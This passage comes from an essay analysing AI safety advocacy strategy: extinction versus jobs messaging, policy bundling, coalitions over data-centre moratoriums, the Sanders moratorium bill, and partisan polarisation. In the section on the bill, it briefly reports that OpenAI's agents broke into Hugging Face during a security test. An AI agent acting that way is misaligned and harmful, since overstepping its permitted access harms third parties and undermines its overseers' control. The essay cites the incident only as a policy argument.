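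This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, and it removes one reason for groups that work on bias or labour to oppose a separate campaign about extinction. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern among individuals, so their results can't show whether warnings of extinction have displaced other issues in legislatures or budgets. Legislative time and foundation money are limited, so one issue could displace another there even if people remain concerned about both.

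Measuring concern is also a poor substitute for measuring action. In recent experiments on persuasion by AI chatbots, effects on people's attitudes did not correlate with effects on their actions, such as signing petitions. So the extinction headlines could have raised concern without making anyone more likely to join a campaign, which would fit the low score in Social Change Lab's trial.

### Lessons from climate policy

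A campaign can also put AI safety rules in the same bill as other popular measures. There is more research on this in climate politics. In 2020 the political scientists Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes published *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US*. Stokes has also campaigned for climate legislation.

They used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge packages whose contents vary at random. One package might join a carbon tax to a job guarantee, while another joins a clean energy standard to affordable housing. Because the other contents vary at random, they average out, and researchers can estimate what each component adds:

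effect of a component = average support for packages with it − average support for packages without it

Bergquist and colleagues found that affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage and a job guarantee each increased support for climate packages. If, for example, 54% of respondents supported packages with a job guarantee and 48% supported those without one, the guarantee would add six points.

This supports bundling, but it doesn't show that anyone came to care more about the climate. People who want a higher minimum wage will like most packages that contain one. Similarly, more voters might support a bill requiring tests for advanced AI models if it also protected children, but that wouldn't mean they cared more about the tests. If legislators had to cut something to pass the bill, they could drop the tests and keep most of its popularity.

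Unlike hypothetical packages, real ones also face opponents. The Green New Deal, a plan to combine climate action with jobs and social programmes, was popular with voters in both American parties when few people had heard of it. Abel Gustafson and colleagues found that support among Republicans fell from about two-thirds in December 2018 to less than half the following April, as the plan became better known. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 combined clean energy subsidies with cheaper prescription drugs. It passed without any Republican votes, and in 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of the subsidies ahead of schedule.

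In 2022, however, Mildenberger and other colleagues reported that Canada and Switzerland had gained little public support for their carbon taxes by returning some of the money to households. Canada abolished its consumer carbon charge three years later. None of these cases repeats the 2020 experiment, but together they suggest that surveys of hypothetical packages will overstate how much support real ones keep. A bundle could still be worthwhile if it gets a law passed that would otherwise fail, but for AI safety it also risks tying the issue to one party.

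### From water and jobs to rules for frontier AI

None of these studies measured what matters most to a safety campaigner, which is whether people who act on water or jobs go on to support rules for frontier AI, the most capable systems. A simple formula shows why this matters:

people who act for frontier rules = people who act at all × share of them who go on to act for frontier rules

Suppose Social Change Lab's index is proportional to the number of people who act. An extinction message would then move 14 people for every 100 moved by an environmental message. If 80% of those 14 went on to act for frontier rules, the extinction message would produce about 11 supporters. The environmental message would produce as many if just over 11% of its recruits did the same, so even modest spillover would favour it. But the index may not be proportional to action, and nobody knows what share of recruits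 would go on to act for frontier rules.

It could be low. A company can satisfy people who oppose a data centre over its water use by recycling the water or building elsewhere, without changing how it trains or tests its models. Support based on jobs may be just as conditional. In an 11-country survey from spring 2024, described by Social Europe, people most wanted strict rules on workplace AI when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and wanted them much less when AI also created new jobs. A safety campaign built on unemployment could therefore lose its supporters if the economy did well while AI systems became more dangerous.

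Trippenbach and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that outrage over chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help control more dangerous systems. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a lasting environmental agenda. But they call this spillover "contingent" and warn that governments could stop at age limits for chatbots.

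In 2025 California adopted a law on companion chatbots and another that requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Public outrage over chatbots may have helped the frontier law pass, but it can't have created the original demand for one. The legislature had already passed a stricter frontier bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed that September, a month before news of a Florida teenager's suicide caused a surge in searches about companion chatbots.

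Some people already connect the issues. Seismic sorted its survey respondents into 20 groups by attitude. One group, which it calls "World Guardians", includes an estimated 31.2 million people across the five countries. They worry about climate change more than average, expect AI to make it worse, and are the most likely of the groups to think there is too little AI regulation, at 60%. They also vote and sign petitions more than most. A message linking the issues would probably appeal to them. But Seismic chose to highlight this group because its members were already concerned and politically active. The survey identifies an audience, but it doesn't show that any message would change what they do.

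It is also unknown how long the effects last. Signing a petition a few minutes after reading about a harm is much easier than attending meetings for two years while a bill goes through a legislature. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* warned against assuming that short-term results would last, because the lab's newer research suggested that the initial backlash against disruptive protests fades. Effects that help a campaign could fade too. A better trial of AI messages would contact the same people three months later and ask them to write to their representative about a specific frontier AI bill.

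Legislators may also respond to different messages than the public does. These experiments tested ordinary adults. ControlAI, which warns politicians about extinction, says that more than 100 British parliamentarians support its calls for safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*. A group could therefore talk about extinction in private meetings with legislators and about jobs in its advertisements, though both messages would need to support the same demand.

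Public pressure may also matter less than campaigners hope. The forum post's author cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. The author argues that votes count for more once an issue becomes prominent, and gives online child safety in Britain as an example. But gun control has been prominent in America for decades, and the author concedes that enormous public pressure for it has produced little federal law.

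## Influence: coalitions with environmental and labour groups

A safety group that struggles to recruit the public can look for partners that already have members. Trade unions and environmental groups have staff, money and contacts in legislatures, and can press for the same bill for years. They will also want help with their own demands, so a safety group has to work out what it would gain from each partner and what it would have to give in return.

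### How two weak groups can win together

Issue linkage, which joins separate issues in one bill or bargain, is most useful to groups that can't win alone. Suppose a bill needs 51 of a legislature's 100 votes. A safety group has 30 votes for compulsory tests of frontier AI models, and an environmental group has 25 other votes for limits on data centres. Each would lose alone, but a joint bill would pass with 55 votes.

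Whether they should join forces depends on what each thinks of the other's demand:

payoff = value of its own demand + value of the other group's demand − cost of campaigning

The first two terms count only if the bill passes. Suppose each group values its own demand at 10 and spends 2 on the campaign. The safety group mildly favours limits on data centres (+1), and the environmental group finds the tests a slight nuisance (−1).

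| What happens | Safety group | Environmental group |
|---|---|---|
| They campaign for separate bills, and both bills fail | −2 | −2 |
| They campaign for a joint bill, which passes with 55 votes | 9 | 7 |
| The environmental group insists on a construction ban, ten legislators leave, and the joint bill fails with 45 votes | −2 | −2 |
| It accepts a rule that data centres pay their own electricity costs, and the joint bill passes | 9 | 1 |

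Either group can dislike the other's demand and still gain from a successful joint bill, as long as that dislike is less than 8.

A third group can change the result. In the third row, ten of the safety group's legislators depend on construction unions, which oppose a ban on building. Some of those legislators could also come to associate safety tests with the ban and vote against tests the following year. In the last row, the environmental group keeps the ten votes by settling for a rule it values at only 4, but a group whose members joined to stop construction might refuse that compromise.

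### One word, several demands

A linked bill states what each partner wants, but some alliances depend on leaving that vague. Andrew Critch introduced the term "conflationary alliance" in a 2023 essay about the word "consciousness". He had asked about 30 people what they meant by the word. Their answers differed widely, yet most agreed that consciousness was valuable. Critch argued that this confusion helps people with different values support one another, and gives them a reason to resist a precise definition, which would exclude some of them.

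In American arguments about data centres, "guardrails" means different things to different groups. To a safety campaigner it might mean tests that a model must pass before release. The American Infrastructure Alliance, a coalition of AI companies, investors and unions, uses it for rules on electricity costs, water and community benefits that would allow construction to continue (Indiana Public Media, *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails*, 2026). Both could support "guardrails for AI" until they had to agree on what a law should require.

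### The argument over a big tent

The case for a broad coalition, or "big tent", assumes that allies bring many supporters, that their demands overlap with those of safety groups, that they will stay after a partial win, and that they won't attract more opposition than support.

Some advocates focus on who causes the harm: a few AI companies whose decisions affect everyone and receive little oversight. People who think today's AI is dangerously stupid and people who think it is close to superintelligence can both support slowing these companies down and scrutinising them publicly. Advocates point to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and say that small coalitions have halted its development for at least a decade.

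Groups that oppose the same AI companies can want different things from them. A tax on the companies would share their profits more widely without making their models safer, and breaking the companies up could leave more developers racing one another.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the political case for such coalitions. Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that large protests will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He sees these issues as symptoms of unaccountable corporate power, which he thinks people worried about extinction are also fighting. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, calls such issues "side roads" to his own destination.

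Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a movement that tries to satisfy everyone could drop existential risk from its agenda, and that popular demands often make poor policy. He thinks safety advocates' main assets are their expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever organises voters will shape the result.

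A former PauseAI worker changed his mind on this question after about a year with the organisation. He had thought that people who joined for other reasons would come to worry about extinction, much as some people become vegan for the environment and later accept the moral arguments. But they were harder to recruit than he expected. Organisers of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. He now wants every campaign to put extinction first, even when its immediate subject is something else, such as a company's broken safety promise.

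This is one person's experience, and a post in a Facebook group is a poor test of an alliance. A union with paid organisers might have produced better results. Still, advocates often assume that concern will spread from one issue to another, and his account is one of the few pieces of direct evidence on whether it does.

Other sceptics object that the policies they think would help are too radical for a coalition of people who are only half convinced. A treaty with China to pause frontier AI, for example, would require legislators to understand why superintelligence might be uncontrollable, and a coalition on jobs or electricity would not teach them that. This is a strong objection to using a broad coalition to win a treaty, but a much weaker one to using it to win audits or protection for whistleblowers, which legislators can support without thinking about superintelligence.

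### What the Sanders bill demands

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez made the most ambitious attempt to link these issues in American law on 25 March 2026, when they announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the bill as a pause to ensure the safety of humanity.

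Sanders, in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, sets out two findings. The first is that experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences from unchecked AI. Most of the ten examples concern something more ordinary:

- Jobs. Elon Musk, Dario Amodei, Bill Gates, Mustafa Suleyman and Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predict that AI will replace some or most human work. Jeff Bezos has reportedly pushed Amazon towards replacing at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots.
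- Surveillance. Larry Ellison expects constant recording to keep citizens on their best behaviour.
- Electricity. Mark Zuckerberg is building a data centre in Louisiana that will use three times as much as New Orleans.
- Speed. Demis Hassabis expects a revolution ten times bigger and ten times faster than the industrial revolution.
- Extinction. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%.

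Only Hinton mentions extinction directly, but Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" and Amodei's doubt that society is mature enough for the power AI will bring also suggest catastrophe.

The second finding, that experts and AI executives have called for regulation and pauses, is much closer to the concerns of safety groups. The evidence cited includes Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons and his wish to slow AI down, Hassabis and Amodei's conditional support for slowing down, and Sam Altman's call for coordination on superintelligence. It also includes quotations from the 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* and from the demand by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a ban on superintelligence.

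The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws that met all of these conditions:

| Condition for lifting the moratorium | Does it concern catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|
| The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or the future of humanity | Partly |
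| Policies prevent AI from displacing workers | No |
| The American people share the wealth that AI companies generate | No |
| New or upgraded data centres don't raise consumers' utility bills | No |
| They don't worsen climate change or harm the environment | No |
| Affected communities can approve or reject them | No |
| They receive no government subsidies | No |
| They create union jobs with strong labour standards, including prevailing wages, apprenticeships and project labour agreements | No |
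| The law expressly ends the moratorium | No; this is procedural |

Only one of the eight substantive conditions concerns catastrophic risk, and that condition also covers privacy and family well-being. A review before release would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test, so a rule that applied only to products about to be released might not have prevented the attack.

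Nat Purser, a policy advocate at Public Knowledge, calls the bill a "progressive policy grab bag" in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. She argues that tying so many problems to one solution makes Congress less likely to solve any of them. If Congress had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, it would have about a 17% chance of meeting them all.

Making the end of a moratorium depend on eight difficult reforms would give Congress a strong reason to repeal it, and the safety review could disappear with everything else. People who want a long pause may still see the requirement as an advantage, because without a repeal the moratorium would continue until Congress met every condition.

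### How many people the allies bring

Opposition to data centres is far larger than any protest about superintelligence. In March 2026, Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with moratoriums. In June, more than 500 groups signed a letter about data centres. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

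On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, and the side favouring restrictions won 46. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted about 260,000 votes, with 73% for restriction. Survey researchers writing in TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) put the result at 40 of 41. The two counts evidently include different measures, but restriction lost only one measure in each. By comparison, Transformer estimated that a San Francisco protest in March against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Voting is easier than protesting, but the difference in turnout is still very large.

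The opposition also crosses party lines. Pollsters found these shares opposed to a data centre in their own community:

| Survey | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026, national sample of 1,000 adults (TPM) | 76% | 67% | 52% |
| November 2026, CBS News exit poll (Lundry) | 87% | 78% | 62% |

Much of this opposition is local, however. A Stockton University poll found New Jersey voters evenly split on data centres nationally, 40% to 40%, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. A company could satisfy some of these opponents by building elsewhere.

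Opposition to data centres also decides fewer votes than it might seem. In a national survey by TrueDot.ai, only 3% named data centres as their most important issue, although 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot.ai survey, which is a reason for caution, but a Quinnipiac poll of the New York governor's race found a similar 2%, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026).

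TrueDot also showed how much question wording affects the answers. It asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, only 33% reported any influence.

So allies in this fight could bring a safety campaign many sympathetic voters, but it is much less clear that many of those voters would punish a politician for voting against safety tests.

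### How far their demands overlap

Surveys differ on what bothers people most. In TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills came first at 23%, followed by AI harms and strain on the grid at 15% each and water use at 13%. In the August survey, where people explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. In both surveys, only about one person in seven gave AI itself as the reason, a group that includes people worried about jobs or false information as well as extinction.

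Some people may have connected the issues without naming AI as their main concern. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* reports that voters who think AI does more harm than good mostly oppose data centres in their community, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as their anger about energy prices.

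The demands that have become policy overlap much less. New York is the clearest example, although reports differ about what the state did, partly because there were two measures. In early June the legislature passed a bill for a 12-month freeze on permits (Dalban, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The bill would apply to data centres that use at least 20 megawatts (WXXI News, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul signed a separate executive order, with a threshold of 50 megawatts, which took effect immediately.

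New York's order pauses the state environmental department's review of incomplete permit applications for large data centres, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but another law firm's article, Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026), notes that the order has no fixed deadline and lasts until a different state department finishes an environmental impact statement. Press reports described the order more broadly. Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026) called it a ban, and AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) reported that nobody could build a large data centre in the state for up to a year.

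That department will study energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. The study does not require companies to test their models or report dangerous ones. Denton, Texas, paused new data centres for 90 days over similar concerns about utility costs, the environment and grid reliability.

Hochul's record also gives little reason to think that a politician who takes a popular stand against data centres will regulate AI itself. In November she vetoed a bill requiring AI services to warn users that their answers may be inaccurate, although the legislature had passed it almost unanimously. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Hochul said the bill was too broad and might violate free speech protections, so her veto may be weak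 evidence of how she would treat a frontier safety bill.

Safety groups could try to create more overlap. AI companies need permits and electricity, which gives states something to bargain with. A state could require a company to let outside experts test its frontier models before it connected a large data centre to the grid. That would be issue linkage, because the company couldn't get the permit without the tests. The requirement might face a legal challenge, and residents who wanted no data centre would have little reason to accept it as a compromise.

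### What happens after a partial win

Partners with different aims can accept different settlements. In the earlier example, the environmental group spends 2 on the campaign and receives 9 if the joint bill passes, a net gain of 7. If the bill has only an even chance of passing, the group's expected net gain is 2.5 (half of 9, minus 2). If a company offered a separate electricity rule worth 4 to the group without a campaign, the group would do better to accept, leaving the safety group with its original 30 votes.

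Congress has come close to such a settlement. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centres cover any extra utility costs they create, according to The Western Journal's *AI Companies and Major Unions Join Together for New Data Center Push*. The vote shows how easily legislators can separate electricity costs from the rest of the Sanders bill.

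The American Infrastructure Alliance is relying on voters to make the same separation. In its August survey in Indiana, 19% of people supported building more data centres, but 44% did after hearing about its proposed guardrails. The alliance paid for the survey and chose the guardrails, so the result probably overstates the plan's appeal. Even with the guardrails, most people did not support more construction. Rules on cost and water might therefore divide the opposition but not end it.

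In New York, the tech industry's main trade group prefers Hochul's order to the legislature's stricter bill. As of 23 November, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and she had until the end of the year to decide. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, one of the bill's main sponsors, had stood beside Hochul when she signed the order. Gonzalez's appearance may have been sensible, since a pause that began in July was worth more than a bill that might never become law, but it also let Hochul campaign as an opponent of data centres without accepting the stricter bill.

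Politicians who join late can weaken the demand in other ways. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that colleagues told Representative Micaela Lara Cadena in July that her proposed moratorium was "dead on arrival". By December the incoming governor, Deb Haaland, had promised to pause large projects on her first day in office. Lara Cadena worries that some of the new supporters, including people who had backed a huge data centre for Oracle and OpenAI, will weaken the rules that follow. Co-sponsor Angelica Rubio shares the worry but hopes the new supporters are sincere.

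An announced halt may not be fully carried out, as happened in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott, who had championed data centres, announced a halt to approvals for new ones in early August. The advocacy group Public Citizen later found that the state was still issuing some permits, and officials shut down the automatic system responsible. In September, Abbott ordered a further halt until data centres had completed an audit of their effect on the grid. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed "in name only", and beat him in November after promising a moratorium.

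Local victories can also be incomplete. In Aurora, Colorado, residents celebrated on 23 November when a developer abandoned a 500-megawatt data centre and the city council voted for a moratorium. A few days later they learned that, hours before the moratorium took effect, Microsoft had applied to build another one (OUT FRONT Magazine, *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback*, 2026).

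Some opponents do stay involved after they win. In Wilmington, Ohio, a developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, yet in November about 80% of voters chose to overturn the four rezonings that would have allowed the development. But they were still fighting over the same land, not over how companies build or test AI.

### Labour on both sides

Labour groups have different interests in AI. Building unions want the work of building data centres, while other unions fear that AI will replace their members. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, reports that the Teamsters want human safety operators in robotaxis and self-driving lorries. The AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation, wants limits on the use of AI to monitor workers and to make health care decisions without human oversight.

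The American Infrastructure Alliance shows how companies can use this division. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, reported on 28 September that the alliance's backers include OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and unions of electricians, plumbers, ironworkers, sheet metal workers and insulators. It plans campaigns in seven states to prevent moratoriums. This is also issue linkage, because the companies offer construction jobs and the unions give the industry working-class support that it would otherwise lack.

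The building unions are therefore a real example of the third group in the payoff table. Sanders tried to attract them by requiring union jobs at future data centres, but the moratorium would first stop that work. When Hochul announced her much milder pause, the plumbers' union said it killed "good-paying union jobs".

A deal over data centres could instead win the unions over. *The Data Center Pause We Need*, a joint essay by econjared and Bloom, proposes using a data centre pause to negotiate an agreement between AI companies, unions and communities. Companies would accept union wages and local benefits in exchange for permission to build, within a wider agreement that includes comprehensive AI safety rules. But the three parts described in detail are agreements with unions, agreements with communities, and a plan to make more equipment in America. All three could go ahead without the safety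 rules, and a promise not to strike could speed up construction.

This suggests choosing allies for each demand. Teamsters and teachers may support limits on AI at work that building unions can tolerate. A construction moratorium turns building unions into opponents, so a safety group should support a moratorium only if it expects the delay, or the votes of environmentalists, to be worth more than the building unions' votes.

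Industry would oppose strict safety rules even if safety groups avoided these alliances. Transformer reported that Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, had raised more than $75 million. But an alliance with unions would give safety groups a claim to speak for ordinary workers, which AI executives can't buy so easily.

### Whether a moratorium would make AI safer

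Even if a coalition held together and won a construction ban, the ban might do little about dangerous AI, because existing data centres would keep running. In November, Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, adopted a 12-month moratorium on new applications. ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* reports that 245 data centres are already operating or under construction there. New York's order has even less effect on frontier AI, because the state has not attracted the largest facilities.

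The Sanders bill is stricter because it also covers upgrades to existing data centres, but developers can often get more from the computers they already have. Suppose a company normally doubles both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, which quadruples its effective computing power. If a moratorium stopped it adding computing power for a year, better methods would still double its effective computing power, leaving it where it would otherwise have been after six months. The delay could be shorter if the company used the year to stockpile chips and arrange electricity supplies so that it could expand as soon as the ban ended.

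Governments might still use a six-month moratorium to set up an inspectorate, and researchers might find a serious fault before companies released the next generation of models. But the moratorium would not make anyone do these things. Purser would prefer Congress to act directly by funding a powerful AI Safety Institute, requiring evaluations of frontier models and protecting whistleblowers.

She also expects construction to move abroad. When Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022, companies kept building elsewhere in the region, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. To prevent this, the Sanders bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. This is a credible response because advanced chips are much harder to replace than land or buildings.

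The bill ties the export ban to all the domestic conditions, so a country with excellent safety tests might fail to qualify because it subsidised data centres or had different labour standards. Purser argues that America has a limited and shrinking advantage in chips and shouldn't use it to promote its domestic priorities abroad. An export rule tied only to AI safety would fit an international safety agreement better, but Sanders's environmental and labour allies would have less reason to support it.

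The bill's other defence is that it could change the debate without becoming law. A reader who replied to Purser argued that it introduces people worried about jobs and the environment to the risk of AI catastrophe while taking their own concerns seriously. The reader compared it to the American campaign for more housing, which unites developers, free-market economists and some socialists. But those groups all want more homes, whereas opponents of data centres and opponents of superintelligence share a demand only while both want to stop construction.

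The extinction warnings can also go unnoticed. Purser notes that Sanders's statement about the bill covered the environment and electricity costs first, then jobs, and AI safety last. Sanders cited Denver's moratorium as support for his approach, although the city had acted mainly over land use and electricity. If voters hear mostly about water and electricity bills, they will learn little from the legislation about losing control of AI. Some of the environmental claims are also weak, as the writer Andy Masley has argued about AI's water use.

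### Whether safety becomes a left-wing cause

Purser worries that a moratorium led by progressives could turn AI safety into a "left" issue just when it needs support from both parties. She says it might also push Republicans to think more seriously about governing AI.

The election gave her worry some support. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The connection remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey can't show whether opposition to data centres moved people towards Democrats or Democratic campaigns turned their supporters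 against data centres.

President Trump sharpened the division before the election by saying that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" shouldn't have a data centre. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters opposed having one nearby, but that they still voted for Republican candidates. A Republican senator could reasonably conclude that voters dislike data centres without expecting to lose their seat for supporting them.

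Republican politicians have acted on the data-centre issues that matter most to their voters. Abbott changed his position before the election, Republican senators in New Mexico are preparing their own proposals, and almost every House Republican voted to protect electricity customers. This is good evidence that data-centre rules can win support from both parties, but much weaker evidence that safety tests for frontier models can, because Republicans could support all these measures without regulating AI developers.

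Democrats may not stay united either. In Illinois, where they control the legislature, talks on a 638-page bill about data centres' energy and water use broke down in the autumn session. Environmental advocates blamed proposals from organised labour and the industry, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026). A senator then offered a 48-page alternative that focused on payments and other benefits for host communities and left the hardest questions about energy and water for further study. Safety groups have little reason to expect a coalition to protect their demands if it agrees on data centres but can't keep its own main demands in a bill.

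## Credibility: the cost of a second cause and the cost of insularity

A safety group's allies affect its reputation as well as the bills it backs. A senator who would listen to a warning about AI may stop listening if the person giving it also campaigns on immigration. The 2026 essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues from this worry that AI safety work should, in general, be kept separate from other causes.

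### The astronomer who posts about zoning

The author imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid and calculates that it has about a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning might be correct, but people would wonder how worried she really was about the asteroid, and would start to see it as one more political cause. The author thinks many leading AI safety figures make the same mistake on Twitter.

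The author accepts that AI safety can't avoid politics, because the movement asks governments to regulate computing power and sign treaties with their rivals. The essay calls this "load-bearing" politics, because the mission fails without it. Everything else is "hobby politics", such as opinions on the Middle East, feminism or housing in San Francisco. Each hobby opinion reduces the credibility that the whole movement shares, so one person's posts can spoil another's meeting with a legislator.

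The author proposes three rules:

- Safety organisations should endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety, and take no position on unrelated issues.
- The more public someone's safety role is, the more they should keep their other causes to themselves.
- The movement should deliberately look for champions on both the left and the right.

These rules are easier to apply to feminism than to jobs. Someone who fears gradual disempowerment thinks labour markets are part of the mission. One commenter pointed out that many people in the field see their causes as one problem, a failure of coordination, and they would call almost everything essential. A stricter test is whether a demand about AI would fail without the extra position. A group that wants inspections of AI companies needs a position on the inspectors' budget, but not on abortion.

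The essay is also mostly about opinions that have nothing to do with AI, so it is a much weaker argument against *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose principles on children and monopolies all concern AI.

### Whether distance from the left helped the AI companies

Another commenter replied that the left already wants to restrict AI, while the right offers nothing comparable, since conservatives who talk about beating China mostly want to build AI faster. This commenter thought avoiding the left had done damage, because safety-minded people who lacked the left's distrust of commercial motives joined AI companies as "enablers", and the companies then raced one another and worked with the US government. If these people had been part of the left, the commenter argued, they might have opposed the companies from outside.

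The author answered that most of the left thinks AI is a scam, so an alliance would tie the movement to people who reject its main premise. The author also doubted that many left-wing people had joined the companies, since most staff seemed to be apolitical people who like interesting technical work. Republicans hold the presidency until January 2029, and the author named several who have publicly worried about AI, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis.

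The "enablers" claim is plausible, since concern about safety did lead some people to found or join AI companies. But nobody has shown that closer ties to the left would have stopped them. Employees of large technology companies give most of their political donations to Democrats, so left-leaning sympathies don't keep people out, although membership of an organised anti-corporate movement might. If the safety-minded people had stayed away, the companies might have grown more slowly, or they might have hired less cautious people.

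A third commenter applied the essay's argument to two activists. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, posts about dozens of subjects, yet nobody doubts that he cares about software freedom or climate change. Greta Thunberg seemed to the commenter to have dropped climate change entirely, but she joined a blockade of a Norwegian oil refinery in August 2025. The commenter's mistake slightly supports the essay, because it suggests that a second cause can hide the first even from a sympathetic observer.

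### What polarised climate change

The essay's main evidence is the history of climate politics. Climate campaigners had a universal message about saving the planet for everyone's children, but the issue still split Americans by party. The author gives three reasons. Industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes funded efforts to portray climate action as left-wing. The proposed solutions, such as regulation and international agreements, also resembled policies the left already wanted. And activists took up so many other causes that sceptical Republicans concluded the climate was only part of a package.

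Researchers have good evidence on industry campaigns and party leaders, but much less on activists' other causes.

In 2016 the sociologist Justin Farrell published an analysis of more than 40,000 texts from 164 organisations that opposed action on climate change. Those with corporate funding were more likely to have written polarising material. This supports the author's first reason, though it doesn't show how many voters the material reached or persuaded.

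Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, studied how politicians' messages relate to climate scepticism. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and used software to count possible influences in news coverage. Messages from party leaders, especially Democrats, correlated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. Because such trends can coincide by chance, they also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans to test whether these messages cause scepticism. They concluded that Republicans had partly reacted against the people delivering the message.

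Other work supports this. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news more were more sceptical about climate change, but that following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. Scientists agree on both subjects, but politicians discuss evolution much less. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank often critical of mainstream environmentalism, argues that conservatives mostly heard about climate change from politicians they already opposed, and that conservative news outlets carried a more mixed message than people usually assume.

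These findings don't rule out that the fossil fuel industry influenced voters through the politicians it supported. But they change the lesson for AI safety. Democratic leaders seem to have put Republicans off by talking about the climate, which is something the cause needs politicians to do. The issue might still have split along party lines even if activists had kept quiet about every other subject.

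The timing also counts against the essay's third reason. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, ten years before the Green New Deal, the gap was more than 30 percentage points. If most of the bundling came later, it can't explain why the gap opened, though environmentalists' earlier left-wing associations may have had some effect.

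Of the essay's three rules, finding champions in both parties therefore has the most support from the research. The research also suggests that a narrow AI message could polarise voters if only one party's leaders adopted it. But polarisation is not inevitable everywhere. A commenter cited polling in which nearly half of prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, favoured climate action, and suggested that AI safety might instead divide nationalists from internationalists.

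### Whether scientists lose trust when they take sides

The essay also assumes that people trust an expert less when they learn the expert's politics. Several experiments have tested this for trust in scientists, and the results depend heavily on what the scientist says.

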